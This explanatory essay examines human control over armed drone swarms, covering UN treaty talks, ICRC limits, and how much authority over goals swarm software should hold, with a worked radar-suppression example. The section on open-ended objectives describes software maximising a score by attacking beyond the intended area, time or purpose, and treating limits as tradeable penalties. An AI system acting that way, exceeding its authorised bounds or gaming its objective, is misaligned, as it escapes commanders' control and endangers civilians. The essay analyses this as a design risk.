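Campaigners and many governments call for "meaningful human control", but they disagree about what it requires. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, says in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully responsible for weapons only if they have meaningful control over them. Other governments prefer the terms human "judgement" or "involvement", which may leave more room for decisions made in advance.

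Early in the UN talks, the chair's summary of a 2016 meeting said it was unclear how people could keep meaningful control over force when using swarms of autonomous weapons. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli later pointed out that participants in the debate had mostly imagined one operator with one weapon or a few. A swarm adds another difficulty because its members also influence one another.

To make the problem clearer, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli separate three things that people often mean by control:

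| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The orders that people give | Search this area |
| Control | How tasks reach the drones | Orders go to several squad leaders |
| Coordination | How the drones carry out the tasks together | Drones vote or follow a leader |

A person can keep command while software handles the other two. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli therefore argue that interaction between machines does not inevitably remove human control, although they acknowledge that no general method explains how rules for individual robots produce group behaviour. On this view, meaningful control of a swarm depends less on how many drones a person directs than on whether their orders reliably shape what the group does.

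Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, offer a more practical test. They say that a user needs reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects and must be able to limit them as the law requires. Three kinds of measure can help:

- Limits on the weapon, such as permitted targets, time and area, or a fail-safe.
- Limits on its surroundings, such as keeping civilians out.
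- Supervision by someone who can intervene.

Commanders can combine these measures in different ways. A swarm hunting warships in empty sea may need little supervision, while the same swarm in a busy port would need much more. None of these measures requires a person to steer individual drones, but someone would need to be able to stop one that went wrong.

### Is it enough to decide in advance?

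Some governments hold that planning and limits can provide enough control. In September 2026, Türkiye told the expert group that discusses these weapons in Geneva that references to human control and judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase, according to a United Nations machine transcript. The United States argued before the November conference that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy, used well, could reduce the danger to civilians.

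A reasonable argument for deciding in advance is that a planner with a day to study an area may make a better decision than a tired operator with 20 seconds to look at a blurred picture. But the planner cannot know who will be beside the target when the drone arrives.

Others think people must exercise judgement at the time of each attack. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons are unlawful because people who use force have a duty to exercise discretion as events unfold, and programming a weapon fixes the decision beforehand. This position is much harder to reconcile with a swarm that attacks after losing its link. It still allows software to choose which drone carries out an attack that a person has just approved.

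The ICRC takes a position between these two. It holds that a person must judge the lawfulness of every attack, but accepts that the person may do so before launch if the limits are tight enough.

### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons under the following limits, which would form part of a swarm's mandate.

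| Subject | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Targets | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships |
| Duration, area and scale | Limits on how long, where and how extensively the weapon operates |
| Surroundings | No civilians or civilian objects present |
| Supervision | A person can intervene in time and deactivate the weapon, which must destroy or disable itself where necessary |

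The limit on targets is meant to exclude objects whose status can change. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between launch and strike.

People's status can change even faster, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded seconds before a strike. Stop Killer Robots (2025) supports the ICRC on this point, saying that a lawful human target is far harder for a machine to recognise than a tank is. The proposed ban would cover a swarm ordered to attack any soldier it found, but not drones that wait for an operator to identify each target, as Pasika's operators do in Ukraine.

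The ICRC also argues that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, so engineers can predict their performance only as a range of probabilities. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects, and concludes that such weapons, if based on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature. That would make them illegal under existing law.

Uncertainty alone doesn't establish this, though. Gunners can't predict exactly where a shell will land, but they know roughly how widely shells scatter. Similarly, a commander may not know which path each drone will take but may have good evidence that none will leave an empty training range or attack anything except a tank. The ICRC's objection is much stronger when the commander can't predict which targets the drones will choose, especially if their software can keep learning after launch.

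Some writers would go further and ban armed swarms as a category. In 2020, Kallenborn argued for a partial ban on the riskiest autonomous weapons, including drone swarms, because he thought governments were unlikely to accept a complete ban. Such a ban would be difficult to verify because an inspector could not tell by looking at 500 drones whether they coordinated with one another, and a software update could turn uncoordinated drones into a swarm.

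### What governments decided in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. In November 2026 its members met to decide what the expert group should do next. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the main proposals and the result.

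| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 |
| Decision of 20 November | A document whose legal status remains open | Report in 2028 |

The document is to set out how existing law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how governments can put it into practice. The group will also recommend whether to adopt the document as a binding protocol. This goes further than the group's previous task of collecting elements that such a document might contain, but the decision doesn't use the word "negotiate". The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

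The group has ten meeting days a year and works by consensus, so a single government can block a binding rule. But support for such a rule is broad. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling on the treaty's members to move to negotiations. Five countries, including the United States and Russia, voted against it, and nine abstained. Any protocol would bind only the countries that joined it.

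### Draft wording that could affect swarms

The November conference endorsed the elements that the expert group had agreed in September. According to 日本時事新聞, they call for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on an operation's scale, targets, duration and area, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. They also rule out passing responsibility to a machine. The elements are not a treaty, as France reminded the other delegations in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session.

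An earlier, more detailed draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of "one or more weapons" and other components. The draft doesn't mention swarms, but a whole swarm could count as one weapon system under this description, which would make it natural to set limits for the group rather than for each drone.

One limit the draft suggests is on the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself. If a commander allows a swarm six attacks in total, and it splits into two groups that cannot communicate, each group might use all six, making 12. The commander could prevent this by allowing six of the drones one attack each, but some of those drones might crash or be far from any target.

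The text the group agreed in September 2026 treats a specific group of targets differently from a class of targets. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day of the session that a "specific group of targets" meant one that the people responsible for the attack had chosen, such as a particular formation. A weapon that selects which members of a class to attack counts as autonomous. The convoy in the earlier example would be a specific group, while "any military truck within ten kilometres" would be a class.

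The wording most relevant to a swarm's freedom is in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, which says that a weapon must not be able to make significant changes to its mission parameters without human intervention. Türkiye said in September that it understood a later version to permit autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised. On that reading, a swarm could replace a lost drone or find a new route to its target by itself. But if people had authorised attacks only on radars, it would need a person's approval before attacking command vehicles.

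## How much authority over goals must a swarm's software hold?

Even when a person has authorised a swarm's limits, someone still has to settle how much the software may decide within them. Goal-level authority is a set of permissions, and a commander can grant some without the rest.

Armed forces have automated attacks piece by piece. According to the think tank CNAS (2021), US weapons have over time taken on tasks such as identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and steering the weapon at the end of its flight. Software can steer a missile onto a target without having any authority to choose that target.

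### Six permissions

Limited attention and lost links are the two main reasons for giving software more freedom, but they don't justify every permission equally.

| Permission | Does one person's limited attention require it? | Does a lost link require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing routes and methods | Yes for routes in a large swarm; a person can list the allowed methods once for all drones | Yes for routes, if threats or obstacles can appear in flight |
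| Assigning drones | Yes, in a large swarm | Yes, if other drones must take over from lost ones |
| Ranking tasks | No: one ranking covers any number of drones | Only for situations that no rule covers |
| Selecting targets | Only if targets appear faster than people can check them | Only if the swarm must attack targets that nobody identified beforehand |
| Revising the objective | No: it is one decision for the whole swarm | No, if the swarm can stop or return when the objective no longer makes sense |
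| Deciding when to stop | No: one order can stop the whole swarm | The software must recognise the stopping point, but a person can set it |

Software can plot routes and assign drones to tasks without having any authority over goals. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a swarm in which a person chooses the target and authorises the attack, and the drones then work out which of them should carry it out, based on factors such as distance and payload. Letting the software choose the method requires more care than letting it choose the route. A swarm could silence a radar by jamming it, bombing it or cutting off its electricity, and a commander who leaves the route open may still want to allow only jamming.

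A person can rank tasks for 1,000 drones as quickly as for ten, and the drones can keep following that ranking if the link fails. Commanders, not just engineers, can write the rules loaded before launch. Verbruggen, drawing on Scharre's *Army of None*, contrasts two American air-defence systems. Commanders using Aegis, which defends ships, write rules before each mission for how the system may act in particular situations, while operators of Patriot, a land-based missile system, choose from modes that its designers programmed. A swarm could work like Aegis, with its commander setting priorities for each mission.

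It can be hard to tell from watching a drone attack whether software selected the targets. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video of its first Swarm Forge experiment, in which a lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost at once. The narrator said that the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. If Auterion is right, the software handled the details of the attack but didn't choose the targets.

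Permission to revise the objective is the hardest to justify giving to a swarm's software. In *A review of human swarm interaction*, Barca lists changing the mission's objectives among the operator's jobs, along with supplying information that the swarm's sensors can't provide. A new objective often depends on such information. A commander can also write alternative objectives before launch, such as surveying the ford if the bridge has already fallen. Choosing among these gives the software much less authority than writing its own objectives would.

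Permission to stop early is usually safer than permission to carry on, so software could be allowed to end an attack before its time limit but never to extend the limit. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program lists "mission termination or sterilization logic" among its minimum requirements for lethal payloads. Sterilising a weapon means making it permanently unable to explode. Stopping early can still cause harm, since a swarm that stops protecting a convoy too soon may leave people exposed.

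A commander can also divide these decisions by level. Scharre describes strategy-game software that researchers built from separate programs. Some programs handled the tactics of one squad, others moved several squads around, and others handled overall strategy, such as when to attack. He suggests that in a real swarm, people could make the strategic decisions and leave the lower levels to software.

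### Three mandates for one mission

Suppose rescue helicopters have to cross an enemy-held valley between 03:00 and 04:00. Five mobile radars guide the missiles that could shoot them down. Intelligence officers have located radars 1, 2 and 3. They don't know about radar 4, which is elsewhere in the valley, or radar 5, which is on a ridge two kilometres outside it. The commander has 20 armed drones and could give them any of three mandates:

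- **Named targets:** destroy radars 1, 2 and 3 at the positions on this list.
- **A class of target:** until 04:00, attack any radar of the listed types inside the valley.
- **A broad effect:** keep the region's air defences out of action.

The link fails soon after launch, and radar 3 moves before the drones arrive.

| Mandate | What the software decides | What the swarm can do without a link | What it misses |
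|---|---|---|---|
| Named targets | Routes, timing and which drones attack which radar | Attack radars 1 and 2 | Radar 3, which has moved, and radars 4 and 5 |
| Class of target | All of that, plus which objects belong to the class and which to attack first | Attack radars 1 to 4, if it finds and recognises them | Radar 5, and any threat that isn't a listed radar |
| Broad effect | All of that, plus what counts as air defence, where the region ends, which methods to use and when the job is done | Go after all five radars, and perhaps their headquarters or power supply | The purpose of the order, which doesn't mention the helicopters |

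Under the named-target mandate, a person chooses the target, so the swarm is not an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, adds that with ordinary weapons the operator also decides where and when to attack.

The commander could give the drones a chance of finding radar 3 by letting them search within five kilometres of its last known position. But radars of the same type look alike, so a drone might mistake radar 4 for radar 3 and attack it. An order to find one particular vehicle can therefore become a class mandate for a small area.

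Pilots already search set areas for targets that nobody has located. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of strike coordination and reconnaissance, in which a fighter aircraft searches a "box" and finds targets for other aircraft to attack. A swarm could divide the work in the same way. The drones would search the whole valley under a class mandate, but a person would approve each strike, at least while the link worked.

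The broad mandate has an advantage. A radar crew that fears an attack may switch off its radar, which then can't guide a missile at a helicopter. Software ordered to destroy radars might keep searching for the silent one, while software ordered to keep air defences out of action could leave a few drones circling in view and save the rest. But the broader order would also let the software bomb a power station that supplies both the air defences and a hospital.

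Ekelhof and Persi Paoli considered orders such as "establish air supremacy" and "take that hill" too broad for the robots of 2020. They reported an expert's intermediate example from firefighting, in which the commander orders robots to isolate the danger, secure a perimeter and clear a path for emergency vehicles. The robots have to work out what securing a perimeter involves, but a person has already split the objective into three tasks.

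Language models can now turn broad orders into plans, but once the link fails, nobody can check whether a plan is what the commander wanted.

A commander can specify an effect and still limit where, when and how the swarm achieves it. The order could be to keep the radars in the valley and on the ridge from tracking aircraft until 04:00, using only jamming or attacks on radars of the listed types. The swarm could then respond sensibly to a radar that had switched off, but it couldn't attack the power station. It could act against radar 5, on the ridge, only because a planner had thought to include the ridge.

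### Bounded and open-ended objectives

An order of this kind can be written as a constrained problem. Let V(p) be the number of radars that the software expects plan p to put out of action. The software chooses the plan with the highest V(p), subject to five conditions:

- **Area:** every drone stays inside area A.
- **Time:** every attack takes place between times t₀ and t₁.
- **Target class:** every target belongs to class K.
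- **Force:** the swarm makes at most N attacks.
- **Stopping:** the swarm commits no more drones once V(p) reaches V*, the threshold at which the commander considers the job done.

An open-ended objective keeps the instruction to maximise V(p) but has no stopping threshold. It may lack some of the other limits as well.

Suppose the area covers all five radars, and each drone has an independent 80% chance of knocking out the radar it attacks. Sending one drone per radar knocks out an expected 4 radars. Sending two per radar raises that to 4.8, because the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the commander sets the threshold at 4.75, the swarm sends ten drones and keeps ten back.

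Without the threshold or a limit on attacks, the software sends all 20 drones, four to each radar. The commander uses ten more drones to raise the expected total by about a fifth of a radar, from 4.8 to 4.99. If the order also had no limit on area, the software could raise the total further by sending some of the drones to look for a sixth radar. If it scored a point for every minute that a radar stayed silent, with no end time, it could raise its score by continuing to attack after the helicopters had gone home.

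A penalty for each drone can partly replace a threshold. If the software subtracts 0.1 points per drone, a second drone sent to a radar is worthwhile because it adds 0.16, but a third is not because it adds only 0.032. The swarm again sends ten. If an engineer sets the penalty at 0.02 instead, the third drone becomes worthwhile and the swarm sends 15. The number of drones sent thus depends on a setting that the commander may never see, whereas "stop at 4.75" specifies directly how much is enough.

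A threshold can also be set too high. A threshold of 99.9% of the radars on average, or 4.995 out of five, would take 23 drones to reach, three more than the swarm has. A swarm with that threshold would behave like one with no threshold, unless the limit on attacks stopped it first.

The software also has to measure its progress correctly. A crew could switch its radar off at 02:55, wait for the drones to leave, and switch it back on at 03:10. The commander might therefore use the threshold to stop the attacks but keep a few drones watching the valley until 04:00.

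If enemy fire leaves only eight drones, the most they can achieve in this example is 4.48, so no plan reaches the threshold. A bounded swarm does what it can with the eight but is not allowed to make up the difference by attacking something outside class K. This restriction holds only if the software treats the limits as absolute and not as penalties to weigh against the score.

A commander can give a swarm a bounded objective, such as "Keep these radars silent until 04:00, with at most ten attacks", or an open-ended one, such as "keep as many radars silent as you can", without choosing individual drones. The bounded objective takes a little more thought before launch, but the extra work doesn't grow with the size of the swarm. A person's limited attention is therefore a reason to give orders to the group, but not to leave those orders open-ended.

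Designers can also combine scoring with limits. UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms* (2020), a brief by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, describes swarms that receive a goal, weigh the costs and rewards of possible actions, and take the one with the highest reward. According to the brief, parameters such as limits on time or area will bound an operation in all cases.

The Pentagon's contest for swarm software also requires swarms to stay within clearly defined constraints set by the operator, according to NextGen Defense. One sample order in the contest's guidance, which Breaking Defense quotes, tells the vehicles to hold their position and save their batteries until they get another task, unless a threat crosses a named line. The software has to detect when a threat crosses the line that a person has set.

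BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* similarly argues for letting software act within set limits. The company compares the software to a drone pilot, whom commanders trust to fly the aircraft but not to make mission-level decisions. BAE sells military technology and has an interest in reassuring its customers, but the comparison fairly describes this kind of limited authority.

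Hälterlein argues that defining the permitted types of target in advance can't rule out unintended attacks by a swarm with emergent behaviour. He is replying to supporters of autonomous weapons, who argue that a person can remain responsible by setting such limits.

The objection seems strongest against limits that depend on the group, such as a cap on total attacks, and weaker against limits that each drone can enforce by itself, such as a boundary. A limit on target class falls in between, because each drone can check it alone, but the check's reliability depends on how well the drone recognises targets.

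### Why mandates may widen

The best argument for giving swarms wider mandates comes from how armies command people. Commanders have learned to tell subordinates what to achieve and let them choose the method, because detailed plans fail in battle. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote an Indian military document that calls this "centralised intent and decentralized execution". They add that commanders may delegate a wide range of decisions, even the desired end state. Scharre thinks very simple guidance can work, such as telling soldiers to run towards gunfire and shoot anyone in a different uniform. If a swarm could follow guidance like that, an enemy could not easily stop it by cutting its communication links.

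Long periods of jamming strengthen the argument. If half of an enemy's mobile radars move each hour, only a quarter of the positions on a target list are still correct after two hours without contact, and only an eighth after three. A swarm with a list would mostly attack positions the radars had left, while a swarm with a class mandate could look for the radars that moved.

The contest's guidance says that the software must work when the connection comes and goes, and may eventually have to run with no connection to the cloud. Breaking Defense describes the challenge as adapting the plan to new information without stopping to ask a human for instructions. The guidance also requires the display to show realistically what communications are available, to prevent "false assumptions of control".

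Some companies already advertise drones with more independence. Hälterlein reports that, according to the German company Helsing, its HX-2 drone can search for, "re-identify" and engage targets without a signal, and several can form a swarm. The word "re-identify" suggests that somebody may have picked the target earlier, so Helsing may not be describing a class mandate.

An attack by another swarm could leave even less time. If a ship's sensors detect 200 drones three kilometres away, approaching at 30 metres per second, the drones will arrive in 100 seconds. A person who needed five seconds to check each drone would take 1,000 seconds. In ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), a US defence official named Pelini said that a defender facing hundreds or thousands of drones would want software that offers the operator solutions as fast as possible, or software that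 can "operate within a set of parameters".

Pelini's second option, a bounded class mandate, suits defence against drones well because the attackers come to the defender and the area can be small. Letting the defending swarm follow the attackers back and destroy whatever launched them would be a much larger step.

Larger fleets could add to the pressure. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the US armed forces (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A memo of 30 November sets a target for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Its mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which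 means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Newsroom America reports that the Pentagon's statement on its swarm software also mentions using cheap, consumable drones in large numbers.

In these announcements, no one calls for giving swarms broader objectives. To infer that larger fleets will lead to broader objectives, we also have to assume that each commander will have more missions. If the armed forces buy drones faster than they train operators, each operator will have more drones, but group orders can deal with that. A commander with one swarm can rewrite its objective whenever the situation changes, but a commander with six swarms in six places may be tempted to give each a broad objective and check on it only when something goes wrong.

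### Why mandates may stay narrow

Small drones don't stay in the air long enough for much to change. If half of the radars move each hour, about 79% of the positions on a list are still correct after 20 minutes, the longest OFFSET's drones could fly. A named-target mandate would work fairly well on such a flight. But with larger drones that can stay up for many hours, a commander who loses contact has to choose between a class mandate and letting most mobile targets escape.

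Limited munitions also keep missions short. Twenty drones with one warhead each can make at most 20 attacks, whatever their orders. A commander who wants to keep air defences out of action for a whole day has to send one group after another. If each group flies for 40 minutes, that takes 36 launches, and the commander can update the targets, limits and objective at each one. The commander can therefore keep the broad goal and give each group a narrow mandate that serves it. The main exception is a swarm that operates so far from its base that new instructions can't reach the next group either.

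Other units need to know where the swarm will be. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say that every military operation has limits in time and space, partly so that units don't duplicate each other's work or fire on their own side. A swarm that could extend its own area would undermine those limits. If it might operate up to ten kilometres from a point instead of five, friendly troops and aircraft would have to avoid four times as much ground. If the swarm's link was down, they also couldn't know which part of that area it was using.

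Commanders have their own reasons to want predictable weapons. Verbruggen writes that swarms may not carry out missions as their operators intended, which is tactically undesirable, and that the operators would still be accountable. She adds that an adversary would find a swarm even harder to interpret than its own operator does. The adversary could mistake an unarmed swarm that strayed across a border for an attack.

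The military analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt were early advocates of swarming as a tactic for human forces, but Hälterlein quotes their doubt that real swarms should be "fully autonomous or lacking in central strategic control". They thought someone had to keep an overall view, which they called "topsight". Hälterlein also cites a 2016 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warning that it would be difficult to know beforehand whether a swarm's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission.

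The comparison with soldiers also has limits. A lieutenant given a broad order shares years of training with whoever gave it, and usually knows something about the wider campaign. Verbruggen wrote in 2019 that machines could not understand meaning, and that experts disagreed about whether they would grasp an operator's intent in the foreseeable future. Progress in language models has weakened that objection considerably, but a commander also needs evidence that a particular swarm interprets orders as the commander would.

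The shortage of operators may not last, either. Hegseth announced new job categories in each military department to give "autonomous warfighters" a career path, and the November memo set a 4 December deadline for directing the services on robotics career fields. Fleets may also grow more slowly than planned. Replicator, an earlier Pentagon effort to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly, missed a key August goal, according to Defense One (2026).

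An armed force could divide a swarm among several operators, as Scharre suggested, instead of widening the swarm's mandate. In the valley, one officer could direct ten drones against the known radars, a second could use the other ten to search for unknown ones, and a third could approve the strikes. The OFFSET commanders who shared a swarm disagreed about whether sharing reduced their workload, so the officers would need clear boundaries between their jobs. Once the link failed, none of the three officers could reach the drones. But they could have spent the hours before launch working out what the drones should do if a radar moved, a crew switched its radar off, or the helicopters never came.
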